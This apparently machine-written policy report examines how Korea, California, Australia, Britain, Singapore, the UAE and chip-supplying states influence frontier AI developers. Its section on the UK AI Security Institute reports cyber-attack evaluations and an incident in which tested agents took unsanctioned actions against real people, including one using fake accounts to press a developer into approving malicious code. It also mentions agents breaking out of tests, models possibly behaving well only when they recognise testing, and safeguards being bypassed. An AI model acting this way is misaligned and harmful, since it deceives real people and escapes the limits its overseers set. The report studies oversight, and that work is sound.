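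Companies covered by these rules must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The Korean law does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, both of which the EU's code requires developers to assess. The Korean law also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. In July 2026 the Korean government was consulting on a notice for high-performance AI that might partly fill this gap.

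In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding evaluation duty on developers, but their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has one. Article 30 requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI independently checked and certified before they offer it. The law is binding, but a company that tries and fails has not clearly broken it. Under Korean law, companies therefore have a real duty to manage risks, but a much weaker one to have their AI tested.

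Enforcement has been deliberately gentle. The government promised at least a year without fines and planned to investigate companies in that period only in exceptional cases. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in Korea, so the ministry has someone to contact. Korea's experience does not yet show whether a country of about 52 million people can make an American developer comply with a burdensome requirement.

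It is also unclear how much the EU influenced the law. Like the EU's AI Act, it treats sensitive uses and powerful models separately, and Korean lawmakers passed it several months after the EU adopted its own. But the figure of 10^26 operations matches President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required American developers to report on models above that threshold. Korea seems to have combined European and American ideas, as Crum's theory predicts.

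### What California's SB 53 owes to Europe

California's law matters more than Korea's because most leading American developers are based in the state. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, less than three months after the Commission published the Code of Practice. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their new models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns about serious risks.

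| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Framework Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations, which a developer can contest | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Assess and reduce risks, report the results to the ministry | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents |
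| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won | $1 million per violation |

The Californian drafters could have borrowed from Europe, as the timing and similar duties suggest, but SB 53 also has an American predecessor. In February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations and required developers to write safety plans. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice, which Wiener then used in SB 53.

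The definitions also differ. SB 53 applies to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that Schwab and colleagues cite. The two laws share some gaps, such as having no way to combine several small, related incidents into one serious case. Both seem to build on the frameworks that companies had started to publish in 2023, which would explain much of the similarity without any copying.

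Europe may have helped SB 53 indirectly. By the time Newsom signed it, most of the large developers had already agreed to write a safety framework for the EU, so California's requirement to write one added little burden and they had less reason to oppose the bill. Anthropic endorsed it that month, which fits the theory that companies want their competitors to face the same rules. But Anthropic had been publishing a framework for two years and would have had the same motive without the EU. The available evidence doesn't show that SB 53 would have been different without European law.

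California may have more influence on these companies than the EU does. Bradford named the Brussels Effect after the "California effect", the tendency of other American states to follow California's strict environmental rules. A frontier developer that publishes one framework for both California and the EU follows the stricter rule on each point. Where the two require the same thing, repealing one rule would not change what the developer has to do.

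### Whether Australia could set conditions too

Australia is considering whether it can do something similar with a much smaller market. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, a commentary of 24 November 2026, argues that the country can attach conditions to AI companies' access to its market, as it did with social media companies. Foreign Minister Penny Wong was about to give a speech making AI a major concern of Australian foreign policy, comparable to the threat of nuclear weapons. The commentary names no bill, specific conditions or timetable, so for now its argument can only be tested against earlier cases.

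In December 2025 Australia became the first country to require social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies closed millions of accounts in Australia but did not apply the age limit worldwide, because they could easily treat Australian users differently. Other governments, including those of Denmark and Malaysia, then announced age limits of their own. Australia influenced them by showing that such a law was possible, which does not require a large market.

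Market size matters more if a government wants to change the model itself. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and $1 billion in Australia, and a safety measure would cost it $3 billion a year worldwide. The developer would accept the measure to stay in the EU, but would leave Australia rather than adopt it there. If the measure cost only $500 million, the developer would accept it for Australia too, unless a separate Australian version were cheaper. Australia alone could therefore win changes that cost a developer little, such as sharing test results before a release, but would need partners to win expensive ones. The Lowy Institute also expects companies to find a bloc much harder to ignore than a single country.

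Schwab and colleagues found 45 relevant provisions in Australia, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but the binding ones are all in laws for particular sectors. For example, an online safety standard already applies to some providers of generative AI services. The government could extend such rules more quickly than it could pass a general AI law, although this standard covers the service but not the developer that trained the model.

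The American government could also make the conditions expensive. In November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, weeks after the United States had joined Australia, India and Japan in promising more than $85 million for AI in the region. If he carried out the threat, Australia could lose investment whatever it did about safety, and the American government could use any exemption to bargain. Australia would then have to decide whether it valued a condition on frontier models more than the data centres.

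## The United Kingdom's influence through testing frontier models

Britain has a much smaller market than the EU and no law on frontier models, so it relies on expertise for influence. Its AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and developers have changed some safeguards in response. In September 2026, however, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the institute's access to the newest American models.

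### How the institute gets its models

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, the month of the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. The institute is a directorate of the science department, not an independent regulator. It studies what advanced AI can do and develops protections against the risks. Its official job also includes working with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed".

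In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff, far more than the EU's AI Office has working on AI safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies.

The institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the institute test models before release. By the end of that year, it had run pre-release tests on new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

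If a company refuses, the institute cannot fine it, demand documents or delay the release. Once the model is on sale, the institute can test it as an ordinary customer, but only with the safeguards switched on. The institute can test open-weight models without asking, and has done so with two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It therefore depends on companies' consent most when testing closed frontier models.

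### One evaluation, from access to published result

The institute's best-known recent evaluation concerned two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested whether they could break into a well-protected company network without human help. An evaluation like this has five stages:

1. **Access.** The developer provides the model, sometimes with safeguards disabled. A model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about whether it could.
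2. **Building the task.** Engineers create a "cyber range", a simulated network of computers and services. The institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, on its harder ranges.
3. **Running the model.** The model works alone towards a goal. The testers repeat the attempt, because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.
4. **Scoring.** The testers count complete successes and, on some ranges, the steps finished along the way.
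5. **Reporting.** The institute gives its findings to the developer and may later publish them.

Counting the steps a model completes in a test shows progress before any model can finish the test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported results for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

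Zero Energy, the range for the Astra models, was much harder. It had stronger security controls and, unlike earlier ranges, no planted route to compromise. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that the designers had also put the network through a security review.

The AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That result makes a true success rate below about 78 percent unlikely. The median cost was $168. The speed of progress had caught the institute off guard, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'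 UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

The conditions still favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network during the attack and a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result measures what the models can do and is only weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI's *path to astra*, published in September, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got through at this stage, though OpenAI also monitors users it considers risky.

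### What the result adds to OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's safety framework grades its models' dangerous abilities, with "Critical" as the highest level. For cybersecurity, the 2025 version applies that level to a model that can attack well-protected systems in new ways without human help. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical for cybersecurity, and the institute says its result supports that rating.

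OpenAI assigned the rating itself, so the December report did not change it. But the report gives other governments evidence from outside the company, which the European Commission has found hard to get. The evidence is incomplete, because one simulated network without defenders cannot represent every well-protected system. The institute published the report about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. OpenAI may have had the findings earlier, but the public could not use them to question the release.

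The report covers only OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other developers' models later. A company that cooperates may therefore get alarming headlines, while a competitor with an equally capable model gets none. This gives companies a reason not to cooperate when testing is voluntary.

### The nineteen unsanctioned actions

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some of the agents the institute was testing had acted against real people and organisations. The institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems.

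The institute found 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, it called the agents' efforts unsuccessful and said it knew of no harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of the 122 attempts, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

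These figures do not show how often the models would misbehave in normal use, since neither was sold in the configuration the institute tested. The institute urged "caution and nuance". But an evaluator also has to keep its tests from harming outsiders, and it was partly luck that the agents did no damage. The institute published its account within a week of the discovery, faster than OpenAI reportedly did with the Graz wiki.

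After later tests, Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The second explanation would be a problem for every evaluator, because good behaviour before release would then be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

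### Which findings changed something

The clearest documented changes date from 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. The same month, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found an attack that evaded its safeguards. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard system to deal with that whole class of attacks.

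These cases are good evidence of influence by the standard used here, because both companies changed safeguards that protect users in every country and linked the changes to specific findings. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence of British influence, since American testers shared the credit for the changes at Anthropic. The companies' own researchers might have found the same weaknesses later, and the companies had an interest in appearing cooperative, but a description of a particular repair is more convincing than general praise for a partnership. Neither company reported that a finding had delayed or stopped a release.

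Other claims are less convincing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, claim that the institute identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release. That number does not measure how many weaknesses developers fixed. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in the month the institute reported on it, but the company already knew what the model could do, so the timing alone is not evidence that the institute influenced the decision.

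Nor can testers find everything. The institute had helped test the Fable 5 safeguards that Amazon's researchers got around in June.

The institute's findings have had a more direct effect on the British government. Constantin reports that after the December result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience to attacks. That advice may make British companies safer, but it does not change how developers behave or the rules of leading states.

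The institute may have had more effect on how others test. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its free evaluation software, Inspect. Using the same tools is a modest shared norm about methods, and it makes it easier for evaluators to compare and repeat each other's work. The norm does not cover which results should prevent a release.

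### Seventeen days without access

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

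A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that the request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had gone on sale two days before Politico's report. The public could therefore use these models even though Britain's official testers had not been allowed to examine them in advance.

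On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the interruption probably lasted at least 32 days for its models.

It is unclear whether Britain's expertise helped to end the interruption. The reversal came two days after President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a softer American stance on international AI safety in general. The decision permits developers to share their models with Britain but does not require them to.

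The episode exposed a weakness that better testing cannot fix. The United States has its own government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they can examine the same models first. A developer that already has an American assessment has less need for a British one, unless the British testers find problems that the Americans miss. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for Britain's private AI testing firms and develop ways to verify what developers claim about their systems. Verification is the more promising route to influence, because regulators elsewhere also need it and Britain could work on it without waiting for a developer's latest model.

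### Why Britain has not legislated

Sunak argued in 2023 that governments should not rush to regulate AI before they understood it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the party won the election that July. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed an AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand a model.

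Voluntary testing lets companies show testers unfinished safeguards without giving evidence to a body that might fine them, and the repairs of 2025 depended on this kind of access. But an institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

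A British law could require developers to provide their models for testing before selling them there. Testing is a small burden for developers, so they might accept it to reach the British market. Such a law would have covered Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. It would also put an American company in a difficult position if the US government told it to withhold the model. The company might launch later in Britain instead. Parliament has more power over Google DeepMind because it could regulate the company's London staff directly.

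### Whether allies would strengthen Britain's position

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Events since the spring support the case for cooperation. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute after its work on Mythos Preview. The September interruption showed how little this reputation protected Britain on its own.

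The European Commission has the power to evaluate models but too few testers. Britain could supply testers from its institute, which can currently test a model only if the developer agrees. If the two agreed on joint evaluations, and EU rules allowed British experts to take part, a developer could no longer avoid the institute by declining an invitation. The Commission would also get better evidence for deciding whether to order changes.

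But shared expertise would not remove the American government's control over American developers. The White House could ask developers to keep models from ten institutes as easily as from one, unless the countries involved had something to withhold in return. British ministers have also been reluctant to present cooperation as an alternative to the United States. Kendall said it should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with Washington. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global protections against losing control of AI, but thinks it needs the support of both the United States and China.

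Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Britain can do that without a developer's consent, and the institute's findings can help it decide which systems to protect first.

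## Singapore and the United Arab Emirates: high adoption and the influence it brought

By Microsoft's estimates, people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) use AI more than people anywhere else. Any influence that heavy use gives a country over the companies that develop AI should be easiest to see in these two states, which have neither the EU's large market nor Britain's team of testers. Singapore has gained a modest role in how other countries test and discuss AI, and the UAE has gained access to American chips, but neither gain owes much to adoption.

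### Where people use AI most

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. For April to June 2026, it ranked the UAE first at 73.3 percent and Singapore second at 64.3 percent, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Ireland and France were just below 50 percent, the United States was at 33 percent, and Germany was at 32.3 percent. The world average was 18.8 percent.

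Spain and the Netherlands had AI adoption rates above 40 percent in the previous quarter, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Its estimates for some other EU countries differ sharply from the official survey of firms.

| | People using generative AI, January to March 2026 | Firms using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 48.4% | 20.2% |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 42.0% |
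| Germany | 31.1% | 26% |
| Poland | 31.0% | Below 9% |
| Italy | 30.2% | 16.4% |

Denmark and Poland score almost the same on Microsoft's measure, although Danish firms are more than four times as likely as Polish firms to use AI. The two measures can differ because many people use chatbots privately, but a mismatch this large is also a reason to treat Microsoft's ranking with caution.

Microsoft bases its estimates of AI use on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also scales the figures to allow for use on phones. These adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft's products. Anyone who used a generative AI product during the period counts as a user, however little they used it.

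Microsoft also has an interest in the result. It sells AI services, and in 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, and took a seat on its board. But it has published its method, and its home country, the United States, does not rank especially well. Anthropic's September 2025 figures on the use of its Claude models provide a partial check. Relative to working-age population, Israel used Claude most and Singapore second most, while the UAE was not in the top five. Singapore's high position therefore has better support than the UAE's lead.

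A small country has few AI customers even when its adoption rate is very high. Microsoft's percentages imply roughly three million users in Singapore and six to seven million in the UAE, compared with about 17 million in Germany. A developer would lose more by leaving Germany than by leaving both Singapore and the UAE. The United States has a lower adoption rate than France, yet it can cut off other countries' access to the best models.

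### How Singapore drives adoption

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use of AI. Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and national income, so wealth also explains part of their success.

Singapore's government subsidises training for workers and AI spending by firms. Citizens aged 40 and over have received S$4,000 in credit for training courses since 2024. In the February 2026 budget, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised six months of free access to premium AI tools for people who take selected AI courses. Firms can deduct four times their AI spending from taxable profits, for up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At the 17 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable firm that spends S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, about two-thirds of the cost. Wong also set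 up a National AI Council, which he chairs, to direct projects in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare.

Firms in Singapore have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. The country's digital agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), found that 14.5 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, up from 4.2 percent a year earlier. The share among larger firms was 62.5 percent. In a Microsoft survey, 66 percent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Only 24 percent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, slightly below the global average, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Singapore therefore seems to share Europe's difficulty in getting organisations to change how they work.

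### Singapore's tools and guidelines

IMDA released AI Verify, a set of testing tools, in 2022. A bank could use it to check whether its loan model treats men and women differently, or whether a trivial change in an application reverses the decision. The bank runs the software on its own computers, answers questions about its procedures and receives a report. AI Verify sets no pass mark. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models, partly by trying to provoke harmful answers.

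In 2023, Google, IBM and Microsoft joined the foundation that develops AI Verify. That October, IMDA and NIST, the American standards agency, published a comparison of AI Verify with NIST's own guidance on AI risk, so that companies could see where the two overlap. The comparison saves companies work, but NIST did not change its guidance. In 2025 the foundation matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with specialist testers. The tests covered products such as customer service tools, where the main concern is whether the product works safely in its setting rather than whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

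In January 2026 Singapore published one of the first government frameworks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, keep named people accountable, add technical controls, and teach users about the agent's limits. For example, a company could let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve each one. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns organisations that deploy agents. Later that year, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests before any customer had deployed them, so following this advice would not have prevented those incidents.

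Singapore's influence is clearest among its neighbours. In 2024 the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed a voluntary guide to AI governance that closely follows Singapore's 2019 framework. The guide is a shared norm in Southeast Asia, but it concerns how organisations use AI. No frontier developer is known to have changed how it trains or releases a model because of AI Verify or the framework for agents.

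### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore came closest to the frontier developers in April 2025, when more than 100 researchers met there to discuss AI safety. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The result was the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas:

- assessing the risks of AI systems, for example by measuring dangerous abilities
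- building systems that reliably do what their designers intend
- monitoring systems after release and intervening when they go wrong

The researchers looked for work that competitors could cooperate on. For instance, a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers would help both an American and a Chinese company without making either one's product more capable.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise the meeting, told WIRED that Singapore was one of the few countries on good terms with both East and West. He added that a country that will not build the most powerful AI has every reason to get those who will build it talking to each other. The meeting also took place alongside a major machine-learning conference that had already brought many of the researchers to Singapore.

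The document contains no commitments. Its signatories took part as researchers, not as representatives of their companies or governments, and most of the topics were already on safety researchers' agendas. It would be evidence of influence if a developer moved money or staff to one of these topics and credited the meeting. So far there is only evidence that Singapore can bring the right people together, which is harder for Washington or Beijing.

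Good relations with both sides take work to maintain. Chatham House classes Singapore's approach as hedging, which means combining technology from several foreign suppliers to avoid depending on any one of them. Hedging requires expertise and can make all the suppliers' governments suspicious. In early 2025, American officials investigated whether Chinese companies were obtaining Nvidia chips through Singapore. Singapore's authorities charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained such chips, which helped reassure Washington.

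### The UAE's Stargate agreement and its chips

The UAE chose to rely on the United States. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of this is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with partners including Oracle and Cisco, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. The agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

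The American government released the chips in stages.

| Date | What the US allowed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers' projects in the UAE | Matching Emirati investment in the United States |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 | Strict security and reporting |
| July 2026 | Advanced chips without a licence for approved buyers | G42 must become an American company by early April 2027 |

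The first licences went to companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The US issued these licences only after the UAE had made concrete plans for the matching investment, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). G42 received its first chips in May 2026, a year after the announcement.

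The November licence was also small compared with the UAE's plans. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, Stargate UAE would need about 350,000 chips and the full campus about 1.75 million.

The July rule removed most of this obstacle. UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and several American AI companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. Other companies can apply to join the list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*). Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access. That is true for G42 for now, but other Emirati state-owned companies are not automatically covered, and American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply.

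Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the campus's first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by December 2026. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

The UAE attracted data centres mainly because energy was cheap and construction was fast, but the war with Iran has made building there slower and less safe. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, combined with modest increases in building and insurance costs, would make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

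### What the UAE gained and what it conceded

The July rule meets one part of this report's test for influence, because a leading state changed its rules for the UAE's benefit. But the change concerns who may buy chips, and gives the UAE no say in how OpenAI tests its models or when it releases them. The partnership did not guarantee access to models either, since the American order of June 2026 covered Emiratis along with all other foreigners.

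The UAE might gain more influence as an investor. Its state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, on uses of AI that include government permits and investment decisions. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were also discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

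Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered this risk in a 2025 memo to staff that WIRED obtained. He wanted Gulf investment without giving the investors formal control, but acknowledged that the hope of more money later could give them some soft power. Investors could plausibly gain influence this way, though there is no public case of an Emirati investor changing a developer's safety practices. Singapore could gain influence the same way, since its sovereign wealth fund GIC co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026.

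In return, the UAE had to move away from China. Before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese technology companies. The UAE has also promised large investments in the United States, including in data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

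The UAE has yet to make its largest concession. According to Just Security, it has reportedly agreed to turn G42, its leading AI company, into an American company with mostly American owners. G42 will lose its licence-free access to chips if it does not make the change. The UAE would therefore be giving up majority ownership of G42 to obtain chips for it, and the American government would have more control over what the company does.

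Just Security nevertheless argues that the United States got little in return, because the UAE made no new security commitments in July and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. It also warned that political scrutiny would grow if Congress changed hands, as it did in November. The UAE's access remains uncertain because a later administration could reverse the rule.

### Technological swing states

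*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) compares some countries in the rivalry between the United States and China to swing states, which matter in American elections because either party might win them. A "technological swing state" has considerable technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on everyone else. It gains influence by staying flexible and mediating between the two powers.

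Tran argues that the opacity of AI can give a country more influence than its size would suggest. Even developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and rival governments cannot easily check each other's claims about their systems. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. A country that both sides trust to run these checks can gain influence by being useful to both.

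Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays choosing between the United States and China because its chip industry depends on both. India tries to change the subject of the debate, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to emphasise development. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects without joining a bloc.

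Singapore fits this description, but the predicted influence has mostly not appeared. AI Verify issues no certificate that an American developer could use to convince the Chinese government that a model is safe, or the reverse. Tran also argues that Singapore's audits carry authority in the region because so much of the region's data and cloud computing passes through Singapore, but hosting a data centre or an undersea cable does not show a government how a developer trained its model. The Singapore Consensus is the best evidence for the theory, since Singapore did mediate between the two sides, though on research topics, not rules. Tran does not claim to have a complete causal theory, and the paper explains how such states could gain influence more convincingly than it shows that they have.

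The UAE is not one of Tran's cases, and it fits the theory only in part. It benefited from being able to side with either the United States or China, because the possibility that G42 would keep working with Huawei gave the United States a reason to offer the UAE something better. But it benefited by agreeing to choose a side, and neither the opacity of AI nor the need for trusted auditors played a role.

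### Whether adoption did the work

Saudi Arabia's adoption rate in mid-2026 was 31.4 percent, less than half the UAE's. Yet in November 2025 its state-backed company Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips as G42, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia had money, energy and close relations with the Trump administration.

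The July 2026 rule favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia, but the official reasons did not include adoption. Baker McKenzie lists them as the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its support during the American operation against Iran, its own export controls and its commercial ties. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser, whose family controls G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy. The purchase may have helped the UAE, but there is no proof that it affected the decision.

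Singapore published its first AI governance framework in 2019 and released AI Verify in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, so the widespread use of generative AI cannot explain either. Adoption probably makes Singapore's later guidance better, because local banks and hospitals can report what goes wrong when they use AI. But it does not explain why American and Chinese researchers were willing to meet in Singapore. Norway and Ireland also have high adoption rates but have not gained a similar role.

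Larger countries could copy Singapore's training credits and tax deductions, although the cost grows with the population. Six months of a $20-a-month AI subscription would cost $360 million for three million people and $24 billion for 200 million people in the EU, unless suppliers gave a discount. Singapore's neutrality is harder for a large country to copy. The EU regulates American and Chinese developers, so they have more reason to be careful about what they say at a meeting in Brussels than at one in Singapore.

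Poorer countries can use AI Verify's testing tools immediately because they are free and open-source. A Kenyan regulator could ask lenders to run the fairness tests without developing its own, though it would still need people who can interpret the results. Countries with very different incomes can also share a framework, as the ASEAN guide shows.

The Emirati approach is much harder to copy. A country with cheap electricity could offer sites for data centres, but few could also invest tens of billions of dollars in American companies or offer comparable military cooperation. A poorer country that offered only land and power might get a data centre whose foreign owner decided who could use the computers. The UAE itself relies on foreign expertise. Only about 15 percent of its AI specialists studied there, compared with more than half of Singapore's.

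## The Netherlands and other holders of chip chokepoints

The UAE got its chips by offering energy and capital, which the United States can also find elsewhere. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, materials and components that AI chips require and that nobody else can supply in the same quantity or quality. Such an input is a chokepoint if its customers cannot soon replace it. A frontier developer can manage without British testers and, at some cost, without European customers, but it cannot keep training larger models without new chips. The chip supply chain is therefore the strongest leverage that any middle power holds. The Netherlands has come closest to bargaining with it, but has mostly found that it could demand little.

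### How an AI chip depends on four countries

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that often comes from Japan. A machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mainly from Japanese firms. A lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML then projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The light changes the photoresist so that a later etching step cuts only the pattern into the wafer. TSMC repeats this process for dozens of layers, then mounts the finished processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of it Korean, which delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

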